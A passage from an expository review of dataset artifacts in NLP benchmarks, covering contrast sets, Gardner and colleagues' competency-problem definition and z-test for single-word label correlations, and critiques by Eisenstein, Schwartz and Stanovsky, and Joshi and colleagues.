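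They tested five models on small samples of both kinds of data. The table shows their contrast consistency in percent.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 22.0 | 44.0 |

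The generated sets were easier in most cases, although the researchers had kept only items that they considered valid and people could agree on. Llama ranked first on the human version of CondaQA and last on the generated one. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated data is not yet a reliable substitute, even for ranking models. However, the comparison covers whole datasets, including machine-written questions, so it does not show how much of the difference comes from the edits.

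It also gives weak evidence that models do better on data from their own family. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the generated items, and all three OpenAI models did better on the generated version of CondaQA, while the other two models did not. One would expect this if related models favor the same wording and make the same mistakes. But each CondaQA score is based on only about 44 questions, so its standard error is 7 or 8 points. When the researchers asked about each passage in a separate chat, Llama's 15-point deficit shrank to less than one point. On DROP, Qwen gained almost as much as GPT-4-Turbo, which a family advantage cannot explain.

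Gill and colleagues point out that to get harder items, someone would have to generate them, have people validate and answer them, test models on them, and revise the prompts until the models' scores fell far enough. Model scores would then shape the dataset, which Gardner's team had deliberately avoided. For now, Gill and colleagues recommend generated data for large numbers of simple checks, like those in CheckList, and human-written data for complex cases.

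## Why a single word should not predict the label

A contrast set can contain its own shortcuts, such as the added "may" in the grammar-based sets. Anyone searching a dataset for such words has to decide which are a problem, because a word can also correlate with a label for good reasons. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues argue that every correlation between a single word and a label is a problem in a test of language understanding. They also model how these correlations get into a dataset when people collect it, and derive a statistical test for finding them.

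### Competency problems

Gardner and colleagues describe each item by a long list of features that are either present or absent. Usually a feature is a word, so *x*ᵢ = 1 if word number *i* occurs in the item and *x*ᵢ = 0 if it does not. With two labels, *y* is either 1 or 0. A competency problem is a task in which

*p*(*y* = 1 | *x*ᵢ = 1) = 1/2 for every *i*.

In other words, half of the items that contain a given word have one label and half have the other. With three labels, as in NLI, a third of those items have each label.

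A competency problem might have four reviews. "Good" and "not bad" are positive, while "bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the three words occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so no word predicts the label by itself. A model that considers how the words combine can classify all four reviews correctly.

Gardner and colleagues' main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. A reviewer may call a film amazing, but may also write that it is far from amazing, write that it is amazing anyone paid for it, or use the word sarcastically. A competent reader therefore does not judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues argue that understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which reveals little about the whole. The name "competency problem" alludes to "competence", the linguists' term for people's ability to understand essentially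 any well-formed sentence in their native language.

*Competency Problems* does not deny that "amazing" usually signals a favourable review. A company that only wants to sort its reviews should use the word. But the link mostly reflects how often people use "amazing" as praise, and a model can learn that without learning how the rest of a sentence can reverse the praise. The definition therefore describes how data should look in a test of understanding, which differs from how real reviews look.

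The paper assumes this without proving it, and other researchers dispute that the assumption suits every task. It is easiest to accept for NLI, where the label depends on the relation between two sentences. Knowing that "nobody" occurs in a pair of sentences should not reveal whether one entails the other. In *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) adopt the assumption only for NLI and for deciding whether two questions are duplicates, because they consider it relatively uncontroversial there.

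In a contrast set, every word that a review shares with the version edited to reverse its label occurs once with each label, so the shared words don't predict the label within that pair. The words that the editor added or removed may still predict it.

### What biased collection does to a word

To model biased collection, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who draws items from a competency problem. If an item is a negative review that contains "amazing", the person discards it with probability *r* and draws again. The person keeps all other items.

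Suppose the person would otherwise have collected 500 positive and 500 negative reviews containing the word. With *r* = 0.2, all 500 positive reviews remain but only about 400 of the negative ones do. The positive share is now 500/900, or 55.6%. In general, the positive reviews keep their full weight of 1 and the negative ones keep a weight of 1 − *r*, so the positive share is

1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

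Drawing replacements does not change this, because the person treats them the same way. The share is 50% when *r* = 0, 66.7% when *r* = 0.5, and 100% when *r* = 1.

Gardner and colleagues use the discarding of examples to approximate the outcome of many kinds of bias, not to describe how people actually work. The SNLI workers wrote hypotheses and had no reason to discard any. But a worker who often thinks of "sleeping" when asked for a contradiction, and seldom when asked for an entailment, leaves the same pattern in the data as someone who discards entailments containing that word.

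"Nobody" in SNLI is an extreme case. Serrano and colleagues count 2,368 training items containing the word that are labeled "contradiction", and only 13 with another label. If the imaginary collector discards items with either of the other two labels at the same rate *r*, the formula becomes 1 / (3 − 2*r*). A share of 99.5% requires an *r* of about 0.997, which means discarding all but about one in 360 of those items.

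Weak biases can matter too, because they add up. Suppose that ten words each have an *r* of 0.2 and that reviews containing all ten were evenly split between positive and negative to begin with. A negative review with all ten words would stay in the dataset only if the collector kept it all ten times, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. About 90% of the remaining reviews with all ten words would be positive, although each word separately has a positive share of only 55.6%.

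Under the model, hiring more writers also helps when they don't all share the same bias. If some writers avoid "amazing" in negative reviews and others avoid it in positive ones, their biases tend to cancel out. If only one writer in ten has the bias, an *r* of 0.2 produces a positive share of just 50.5%. But when all the writers share a bias, adding more of them doesn't reduce it. Gardner and colleagues expect this to happen when the instructions lead all the writers to think of the same words, or when the bias is common in society.

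### A test for artifacts

In a real dataset nobody knows *r*. What a researcher can observe is the share of a word's *n* occurrences that have a certain label. This observed share, *p̂*, varies by chance. Under the collection model with two labels, its average is 1 / (2 − *r*) and its variance is

(1 − *r*) / ((2 − *r*)² *n*).

The paper prints this formula with the factor (1 − *r*) / (2 − *r*)² squared, which is a mistake. Without any bias, the printed version gives a quarter of the correct variance. The mistake does not carry over to the test itself, which uses the standard formula for a proportion:

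*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

Here *p*₀ is the share expected in a competency problem, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. The *z*-statistic measures how far the observed share is above *p*₀, in units of the variation expected by chance. If *z* exceeds a threshold, the word is an artifact.

The threshold has to be high because a dataset contains so many different words, about 28,000 in SNLI. At the usual 1% significance level, around 280 of them would appear to be artifacts even if no word had any real link with a label. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, which is called the Bonferroni correction. This raises the threshold from a *z* of about 2.33 to about 4.96, and leaves at most a 1% chance of even one false alarm among all the words.

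For a word with an *r* of 0.2 and two labels, the expected *z* is 0.111 × √*n*, which reaches the test's threshold of 4.96 at about 2,000 occurrences. With that many occurrences, the test would find the bias only about half of the time, because the observed share is as likely to fall below its average as above it. For a 90% chance of finding the bias, the word would have to occur about 3,150 times.

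The table shows how large a label's share must be for a word to count as an artifact at this threshold.

| Occurrences of the word | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74.8% | 56.7% |
| 1,000 | 57.8% | 40.7% |
| 10,000 | 52.5% | 35.7% |
| 100,000 | 50.8% | 34.1% |

A common word can be an artifact even if it hardly helps anyone guess the label. With three labels, a word that occurs 100,000 times qualifies if 34.1% of its occurrences have the same label, though knowing this would improve a person's accuracy by less than one percentage point over chance. A word that occurs only ten times can never qualify, even if all ten items have the same label.

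Collecting more data makes a bias easier to detect but does not make it larger. If *r* is 0.2, the expected share is 55.6% for both 2,000 and 200,000 occurrences, while *z* rises from about 5 to about 50. Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets increasingly deviate from competency problems as they grow. The increase is in the number of words with a statistically significant deviation, not in the size of the deviations. Consistent with this, they found far fewer artifacts when they repeated the test on a random 24% of SNLI.

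For the same reason, *z* does not measure the strength of a shortcut. "Nobody" has a *z* of 68.4 in a table in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (Wu, Gardner and colleagues, 2022), which matches the formula. In the same table, "sleeping" is a less reliable sign of contradiction but has a higher *z*, 92.9, because it is more common. To judge how much a word reveals about the label, a reader should look first at its share and then at how often it occurs.

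The test also treats occurrences of a word as independent, which they are not. Gardner and colleagues count a word twice if it occurs twice in one item. More seriously, one prolific worker with a favourite word could push that word over the threshold even if no other worker had the same habit.

### Comparison with pointwise mutual information

Earlier studies had mostly looked for suspicious words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. For a word and a label, it equals

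log (*p*(label | word) / *p*(label)).

If all the labels are equally common, *p*(label) is constant, and PMI ranks words by their share. This puts rare words at the top, because a word that occurs once has a share of 100% and so ranks above "nobody".

To deal with this, Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count before calculating PMI, which pulls the scores of rare words strongly towards zero. Poliak and colleagues used the share itself and ranked the words by frequency. The table compares the measures for "nobody" and three invented words in a dataset with three equally common labels.

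| Occurrences with the label | Share | PMI | PMI after adding 100 | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 1.10 | 0.01 | 1.4 |
| 57 of 60 | 95% | 1.05 | 0.27 | 10.1 |
| 2,368 of 2,381 ("nobody") | 99.5% | 1.09 | 1.02 | 68.4 |
| 8,000 of 20,000 | 40% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 20.0 |

Gardner and colleagues argue that a PMI analysis misses words like the one in the last row, which has a slight but very well-supported link to its label. The table supports this, even for PMI with 100 added to the counts. They also prefer a single test to a combination of arbitrary cutoffs, but their test still needs a significance level. PMI measures how strong a link is, while *z* measures how confident one can be that a link exists. A model is more likely to get an item right because of "nobody" than because of the word in the last row, even though both pass the test easily.

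### What the test finds

When Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, very many words exceeded the threshold. They included familiar give-away words, such as "sleeping" and "outdoors", but also many unexpected ones. The two words with the highest *z* for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which fit the workers' habit of adding a purpose to a caption to make it neutral. "There" had the highest *z* for entailment, and "near" had the fifth highest.

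Datasets written by language models can be even more skewed. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models the original instructions for SNLI's crowd workers and had them write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. For each label, the table shows the most frequent word with a share of at least 80% in the human data and in the GPT-4 data. The *z*-statistics are approximate because they are calculated from the published shares and counts.

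| Label | Human-written | Share | Occurrences | *z* | Written by GPT-4 | Share | Occurrences | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Humans | 95% | 128 | 15 | person | 85% | 11,764 | 119 |
| Neutral | tall | 85% | 418 | 22 | to | 85% | 7,087 | 92 |
| Contradiction | sleeping | 84% | 1,747 | 45 | swimming | 92% | 16,281 | 159 |

The shares are mostly similar, but GPT-4's words are far more common. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's 133,629 training pairs. As a result, a simple classifier that saw only ten words per dataset got more than 60% of the labels right on each of the model-written datasets, but on the human one it barely beat always guessing the most common label. All three models are several generations old, and the researchers deliberately left the output unfiltered, so these results show what can happen without quality control.

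A cutoff such as 80% can also exclude words that are strongly associated with a label. "Outside" has a *z* of 102.2 for entailment in the table by Wu and colleagues, the highest of any single word there. But it is missing from Proebsting and Poliak's list for the human data, which suggests that its share fell below 80%.

The earlier finding that many verb-preposition pairs in the parsing contrast set are associated with one attachment in the training data comes from the same test. Gardner and colleagues searched the training part of a collection of parsed web texts for sentences in which a prepositional phrase follows a verb and a noun and depends on one of them. They treated each verb-preposition pair, such as "use" with "for" or "have" with "in", as a feature, and the two possible attachments as the labels.

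This evidence is weaker than that from SNLI. The threshold was a *z* of only 1.96, with no correction for the number of combinations, so some will have exceeded it by chance. The test also assumes that both attachments are equally common overall. If one is more common, many combinations will differ from 50% for that reason alone. Wu and colleagues guard against this in their own work by adding a dummy feature that every item has, which reveals any imbalance in the labels.

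The test also cannot replace judgement. The combination "have" followed by "of" had a very high share of noun attachments, but Gardner and colleagues do not regard it as an artifact. A phrase that begins with "of" can almost never attach to "have", so the link comes from English grammar rather than the data collectors' habits. This exception is reasonable, but it fits awkwardly with a definition under which no single feature should predict the label.

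### Features other than single words

The test works for any feature that is either present or absent. Wu and colleagues applied it to pairs of adjacent words, the length of the hypothesis and the overlap between the two sentences. In SNLI, an overlap of more than 80% had a *z* of 123.3 for entailment. They also trained BERT on the hypotheses alone and used its prediction as a feature. The prediction had a *z* of more than 420 for each label, far higher than that of any word. With around 183,000 items per label, this means the prediction was right about 80% of the time. It is a weaker signal than "nobody", but it is available for every item.

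*FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) used the same test to filter a new dataset of sentence pairs about finance, in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 had written the hypotheses. The researchers added the number and density of financial terms to the list of features. A general list would probably have missed a link between, for example, a high density of financial terms and entailment.

A dataset can pass the test for every word and still contain a shortcut that uses several words. The four reviews from earlier, "good", "not bad", "bad" and "not good", are a competency problem, but a model could solve them by memorising the phrases. Gardner and colleagues admit that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. They consider single words an uncontroversial choice and accept that researchers may also want to control for more complex features.

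Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, point out that the *z*-test is limited because it examines features one at a time. They trained simple classifiers to predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for large language models, mostly from the words and word pairs in the questions. Such a classifier can combine many weak cues, but it cannot reason about spatial relations or legal arguments. The classifiers predicted the answers well on several benchmarks and no better than chance on others. Where they did well, they did not necessarily need a combination of words, since a few individual words might have been enough.

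### Whether models use these words

An artifact in the training data does no harm if models ignore it. Gardner and colleagues tested this with two pretrained models, ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth of the size. They gave the models almost nothing to work with:

1. For each label, they took words that occur at least 20 times in the dataset and have their highest *z* for that label.
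2. From these they picked the 50 words with the highest *z* and the 50 with the lowest.
3. They made two inputs from each word. In one, the word was the whole premise and the hypothesis was empty. In the other, it was the whole hypothesis and the premise was empty.
4. They averaged the probability that the model gave to the label in question, and compared the two groups of words.

A model that paid no attention to single words would give the same average for both groups. The table shows the difference.

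| Training data | Label | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Entailment | 14.7 |
| SNLI | Neutral | 7.9 |
| SNLI | Contradiction | 12.5 |
| RTE | Entailment | 2.2 |

Gardner and colleagues think the effect is smaller for RTE because the dataset is much smaller. This would fit their theory, in which a small dataset has fewer detectable artifacts. But the two models also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

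They also warn that the inputs are very unnatural. They considered replacing high-*z* words with low-*z* words in real sentences, but most of the sentences would have become nonsense. Using a single word avoids that problem and removes any influence from context. However, a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence. A premise of "nobody" with no hypothesis has no right answer, so a model that favors contradiction there might still label ordinary sentence pairs correctly. The two groups of words probably also differ in frequency, since common words reach a high *z* more easily.

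Serrano and colleagues avoid unnatural inputs by using ordinary test items. For each label, they took the 50 words with the highest *z* in the training data and collected the test items that contain at least one of them. They then compared a model's accuracy on items with the word's usual label (contradiction, for "nobody") and items with a different label. If a model does not rely on these words, its errors should be spread evenly over both groups. They used a permutation test, which considers every way of distributing the same number of errors over the items, to calculate how likely the observed difference would be in that case.

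They trained RoBERTa three times on SNLI, and each time the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 10⁻²². On a dataset of duplicate questions it was below 10⁻¹⁶. On QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the probabilities ranged from 0.006 to 0.053, so the evidence is much weaker. Smaller models without any pretraining showed a very clear difference on all three datasets, so a model can acquire this kind of bias without pretraining.

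These probabilities do not measure how many answers the words affected, for the same reason that *z* does not measure the strength of a shortcut. Items with an unusual label may also be harder or have more labelling errors. Serrano and colleagues raise this possibility for the word "favorite" in SNLI. A photo caption rarely establishes what someone's favourite thing is, so a hypothesis containing the word should nearly always be neutral, and some of the exceptions may be poor examples. The researchers also left out very common words such as "for" and "to", whose high *z* they attribute to frequency. Their results support the claim that models use artifacts in natural text, but not for the most common words, which had some of the highest *z*-statistics in the original analysis.

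## Objections to treating every single-word correlation as spurious

In SNLI, "sleeping" is correlated with the contradiction label because of how crowd workers wrote their sentences, while in film reviews "amazing" is correlated with a favourable verdict because people use it as praise. Gardner and colleagues call both correlations spurious, and three papers from 2022 object to this on different grounds.

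The disagreement is partly about what "spurious" means. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% used a causal definition. More often, researchers asked whether a correlation carries over to new data (44% of papers), is relevant to the task (36%), does harm (28%) or is one that a person would use (18%). The correlation for "amazing" is relevant, unlike the one for "sleeping", but it may not carry over to texts with more sarcasm. Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset. The most common test therefore makes every correlation spurious unless researchers specify which new data they mean.

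### Eisenstein's pizza reviews

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, examines the claim with a small artificial language. Every sentence has a food, a verb that may be negated and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious" or "The sushi wasn't disappointing". A random process builds each sentence in two steps:

1. It picks a food and a sentiment. "Pizza" with a positive sentiment and "sushi" with a negative one each have a probability of (1 + α)/4. The other two combinations each have a probability of (1 − α)/4.
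2. It picks words to express the sentiment. A positive sentence is un-negated with probability β₊ ("was delicious") and otherwise negates a critical adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence is un-negated with probability β₋ ("was disappointing") and otherwise negates an approving adjective ("wasn't delicious").

"Pizza" predicts the sentiment whenever α is not zero. With α = 0.2, for example, 60% of the pizza sentences are positive. Negation predicts the sentiment if β₊ and β₋ differ, and the adjective predicts it if β₊ and β₋ do not add up to 1.

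Suppose that positive and negative sentences are equally common and that 90% of each are un-negated. Approving adjectives such as "delicious" then occur in 90% of the positive sentences and 10% of the negative ones, so 90% of the sentences with "delicious" are positive. People who dislike a meal usually call it "disappointing" instead of "not delicious", and this is enough to produce the correlation without a biased annotator.

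The table shows what happens with other amounts of negation.

| Positive sentences without negation (β₊) | Negative sentences without negation (β₋) | Sentences with "delicious" that are positive | Sentences without negation that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the third row, most negative reviewers write "wasn't delicious". This balances "delicious", but 90% of the sentences with "wasn't" are negative. Only the last row balances both words. Even if 55% of the sentences with each label were un-negated, rather than half, 55% of the sentences with "delicious" would be positive, and the *z*-test at its SNLI threshold would be expected to flag the word after about 2,500 occurrences. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects hardly any realistic dataset to meet them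 all.

Eisenstein also thinks that Gardner and colleagues blame annotators' biases too narrowly. This is only partly fair, because they also list word frequencies in the source texts as a cause, with "amazing" as their example. To his main objection, they can reply that their standard is meant for tests, and a test writer can include as many negated sentences as un-negated ones. A model that uses only the adjective gets 90% of the sentences in the first row right, but 50% of those in the last row. Eisenstein agrees that a model that relies on negation being rare has not mastered the task.

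Exact balance is also unnecessary in practice. If 55% of the examples containing "delicious" have the same label, a model that relies on the word gains only five points over guessing. But Eisenstein's example shows that a word can fail the *z*-test even when the data were collected well, so the test cannot identify the cause of a correlation.

### Counterfactual invariance

Eisenstein also objects that the theory treats "pizza" and "amazing" alike. In "The pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A label is counterfactually invariant to part of a text if changing only that part never changes the label.

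*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "counterfactual invariance" and defines it for a model's predictions. Let *Z* be something that should not affect the prediction, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review, and let *X*(*z*) be the review as it would have read if *Z* had been *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z′*)) for all values *z* and *z′*. Such a model gives the same answer for "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food".

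Eisenstein asks the same question about the true label and compares the answer with whether the word predicts the label. All four combinations can occur in the pizza language.

| | Changing the word never changes the label | Changing the word can change the label |
|---|---|---|
| The word predicts the label | "pizza" if reviewers prefer pizza to sushi | "delicious" if negation is rare |
| The word does not predict the label | "pizza" if they like both equally | "delicious" if half of all sentences are negated |

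So neither property implies the other. Eisenstein would focus on words that predict the label even though changing them never changes the label, like "pizza" in the top left cell.

Links of this kind usually come from the circumstances in which people wrote or collected the texts. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, describe a classifier that reads medical records from several hospitals and predicts a diagnosis. The hospitals differ in how common the illness is and how they format their records, so the formatting predicts the diagnosis at those hospitals but not at a new one. Veitch and colleagues add that selection can also create such links. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films get that many, then horror will seem to be associated with high ratings.

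Eisenstein expects the link with "pizza" to be fragile too, since reviewers who dislike pizza are much easier to imagine than reviewers who use "amazing" as criticism. More generally, the frequencies of words and constructions vary between kinds of text, while the meanings of words are mostly stable.

However, this principle also counts against "delicious". How often people use negation is a frequency, and if the un-negated share fell from 90% to 60%, so would the accuracy of the rule that "delicious" means a positive review. A rule based on "pizza" would lose just as much accuracy if α fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The way "delicious" combines with negation would stay the same, and this is what Gardner and colleagues want to test.

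Their criterion is also easier to apply, because it needs only word counts. Counterfactual invariance requires knowing which changes to a text would not change its label. Eisenstein accepts this but argues that any useful definition of "spurious" requires such knowledge. A complete causal model of language is out of reach, but people often know enough for a particular task. For example, they know that a review's sentiment should not depend on which actors are in the film.

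Neither criterion explains why researchers worried about "not" before they worried about adjectives. In the pizza language, negation and the adjective play the same role, since changing either one reverses the sentiment.

### How much to balance

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept for the sake of argument that single words should not predict the label, and ask why anyone would stop there. They use this example:

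| | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Training | very good | Positive |
| Training | very bad | Negative |
| Training | not good | Negative |
| Training | not bad | Positive |
| Test | not very good | Negative |
| Test | good | Positive |

The training items are a competency problem, but a model can still solve them by memorising pairs of words, as it could with the similar reviews earlier. Such a model will label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good", and it can only guess the label of "good", which contains no pair.

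Balancing pairs of words as well would mean adding each of the four two-word texts again with the opposite label, such as "very good" with a negative label. There would then be nothing left to learn. Likewise, if the longest text in a dataset has *n* words and every combination of up to *n* words is balanced, each complete text is as likely to have one label as another. Schwartz and Stanovsky conclude that too little balancing leaves shortcuts in the data and too much removes what a model is meant to learn. They leave open whether an amount in between would avoid both problems.

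The example challenges Gardner and colleagues' admittedly arbitrary choice of which features count as simple. They never proposed balancing everything, since some combinations of words have to predict the label, but the definition doesn't specify whether "very good" should be one of them.

The choice is easier in practice than in Schwartz and Stanovsky's example, which assumes that nobody can add longer texts. An editor can balance "very good" by adding "not very good" with a correct label. The NLI contrast set in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) does something similar for the word pairs most strongly tied to one label. In the original data, the label was contradiction in all examples with "nobody is" and 86% of those with "is sleeping". Both figures are 50% in the contrast set, so the rest of the sentence pair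 has to determine the label.

Memorised pairs also help a model only if they predict the label in the test data. Gardner and colleagues suggest using different editing procedures for the training and test data, so that patterns from one are less likely to work on the other. The two test items in the table above are already enough to detect a model that has memorised the training phrases.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also describe an arms race in which dataset builders filter out the items that are easy for current models, and larger models soon solve what is left. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on HellaSWAG, a test of common sense built this way, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style problems. They take this as a sign that stronger models detect subtler correlations. But scores would also rise if the models had become better at the task, so the trend alone does not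 show which happened.

### Default meanings

Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that a perfectly balanced dataset would be undesirable even if someone could build it. Speakers leave out most of what they mean, and listeners fill the gaps with the most likely assumptions. When the paper appeared, the sensible default answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, but the answer would be Donald Trump in a conversation about 2019 and Josiah Bartlet in one about the first season of *The West Wing*. People also assume that someone who receives a gift is pleased, although the gift may disappoint them. On this view, knowing such defaults is part of understanding language, and a dataset balanced to remove them prevents a model from learning them.

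This is a good objection to balancing all of a model's training data, but a weaker one to balancing a test, which doesn't remove anything the model has learned. A test with questions only about the current president cannot show whether a model uses the context, because the default answer is always right. Adding questions about 2019 can show this. But a test of only exceptions would not show whether the model has learned the default, so a complete evaluation needs both kinds of question.

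Defaults can also mislead a model when a text is ambiguous. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave RoBERTa the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could introduce praise or criticism. The model labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. The researchers would prefer it to abstain or ask for more information. This preference is in some tension with their defence of defaults, and they acknowledge that a model also needs to distinguish cases where an educated guess is reasonable. They make one exception, for social biases, arguing that a model should not default to treating a doctor as a man, even if most doctors in its training texts are men.

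### Necessary and sufficient words

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) object that the theory puts words that are irrelevant to the label in the same category as words that are needed to determine it. In the review "Spielberg's new film is brilliant", any other director's name would leave the label positive, so a model should ignore the name. But the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", and nobody could tell without knowing that the hypothesis contains "not".

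Joshi and colleagues describe the difference with two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* concerns texts that contain the word and have a certain label. It is the probability that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it.
- The *probability of sufficiency* concerns texts that lack the word and have a different label. It is the probability that putting the word in would produce the label in question.

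The probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are both averages over many contexts. For the director's name, both are close to zero. "Not" has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency. For example, adding "not" to "The dogs are hungry" leaves it neutral towards a premise about dogs running through a field.

Joshi et al. (2022) define the spuriousness of a word as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency. They concede that, strictly applied, this definition makes all words spurious because context can alter the effect of almost any word. That is close to the position they criticise. In practice, they suggest treating a word as acceptable if its probability of sufficiency is high.

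In the pizza language, every un-negated positive sentence has an approving adjective, so negating it always makes it negative. Under this definition, "wasn't" therefore has a probability of sufficiency of 1 and a spuriousness of 0 for the negative label, regardless of how well it predicts that label in the data. The calculation excludes sentences such as "The pizza was disappointing", which negation would make positive, because they already have the negative label. High sufficiency in this sense therefore does not mean that a model could safely label a sentence from the word alone.

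Joshi and colleagues also read the theory as objecting to any reliance on a single word, but the definition of a competency problem only requires that no word predict the label on its own. In the set with "very good" and "not bad", replacing "not" with "very" reverses the label every time, yet "not" alone doesn't predict the label. A model has to combine the word with the adjective to solve the task. A word can therefore be necessary even when it is equally common under each label, at least in data designed to be balanced.

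Later work still disagrees about which words belong in which category. *UNMASK* (2026) calls negation and shared words in NLI logically independent of the label, while Joshi and colleagues consider both necessary. Much of this disagreement comes from how each side edits the text. Joshi and colleagues replace a word with another that fits, so "will not grow" might become "will also grow". This changes the label, and a good model should change its answer too. The *UNMASK* method removes the pattern but preserves the label, for example by changing "will not grow" to "will stay the same", so a good model should keep its answer.

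*UNMASK* also reports that BERT did not depend on any of the 13 sentiment-word patterns tested in two collections of film reviews, although the patterns predicted the labels well. When the words were absent but the sentiment was unchanged, the probability of the original label fell by less than one percentage point on average. The paper's explanation is that sentiment words are what the task measures. Another possible explanation is that the rest of the review still contained enough evidence. The result comes from a single training run on each collection, but it shows that a strong correlation in the data does not prove that a model depends on it.

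### When two tests of the same cue disagree

Irrelevant and necessary words need different tests. To check whether a model relies on a director's name, a tester can change the name and see whether the answer stays the same. This does not work for "not", because changing that word may also change the right answer. The tester has to keep "not" and change something else, so that "not" occurs with different labels.

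HANS, the test set built around the shared-words rule, works this way. Joshi and colleagues compared it with ordinary MultiNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. They trained both models in the table on MultiNLI.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MultiNLI, entailment | MultiNLI, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
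| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa appears to mistake shared words for entailment often when tested on HANS, but hardly ever when tested on MultiNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute this difference to what else the tests require. Many HANS items depend on passive sentences or on words such as "probably", as in "Probably the artists saw the authors", and these are rare in MultiNLI. If the label changes while the cue stays the same, some other feature must have changed, and a model that does not understand that feature will fail whether or not it relies on the cue.

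This is a serious problem for using a HANS score to measure how strongly a model relies on shared words. But, as in the original HANS study, difficulty alone does not explain such one-sided errors, since RoBERTa rejected only 0.1% of the true entailments. It most likely treats shared words as a sign of entailment when it cannot work out the sentence, and does better when the construction is familiar.

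The MultiNLI score may also overstate the model's ability. Those items come from the same collection as the training data, so they may contain other cues. For example, a pair that shares many words but has "not" in only one sentence could be easy to recognise as a contradiction. Joshi and colleagues did not check for this.

Label-changing edits in contrast sets create the same difficulty, since a model may fail on an edited example because it relies on a cue or because it can't handle the edit itself. One remedy is to build several sets that keep the cue but change the label in different ways, such as by using the passive. If a model fails on all the sets, the cue is the likely cause, but if it fails only on the passive sentences, it probably has trouble with passives.

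### Language, test data and training data

The critics and Gardner's team agree that context can overturn what a single word suggests, and that models often give single words too much weight. Schwartz and Stanovsky also say that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can help models generalise. Much of the dispute arises because the competency assumption can be read as a claim about language, about good test data or about good training data.

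The assumption that no single word is informative about the label is false as a claim about the language people use, as Gardner and colleagues concede in their remarks on "amazing". They still call it "a reasonable description of complex language understanding problems", and Eisenstein objects to this.

Treating every single-word correlation as spurious is most convincing as a standard for test data. The objections show that test authors need to choose which features to balance and should not expect exact balance. They do not show that a test is better when a single word gives away the answer. Several recent benchmarks fall short of the standard, though this does not prove that models exploit the cues. Pacchiardi and colleagues compared how 44 large language models scored on items that simple word-based classifiers had got right and on items the classifiers had got wrong. On benchmarks where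 the classifiers did well, the language models often scored higher on the items the classifiers had got right. But there were exceptions, and some models showed the same gap on benchmarks where the classifiers did badly. Pacchiardi and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

The case is weakest for training data. Gardner and colleagues say only that balanced data is "presumably" needed for training as well, and the critics disagree most on this point. Schwartz and Stanovsky fear that models trained on balanced data would lose useful defaults. Joshi and colleagues doubt that balance is enough when a model has seen too few examples of a difficult combination, such as a double negation.

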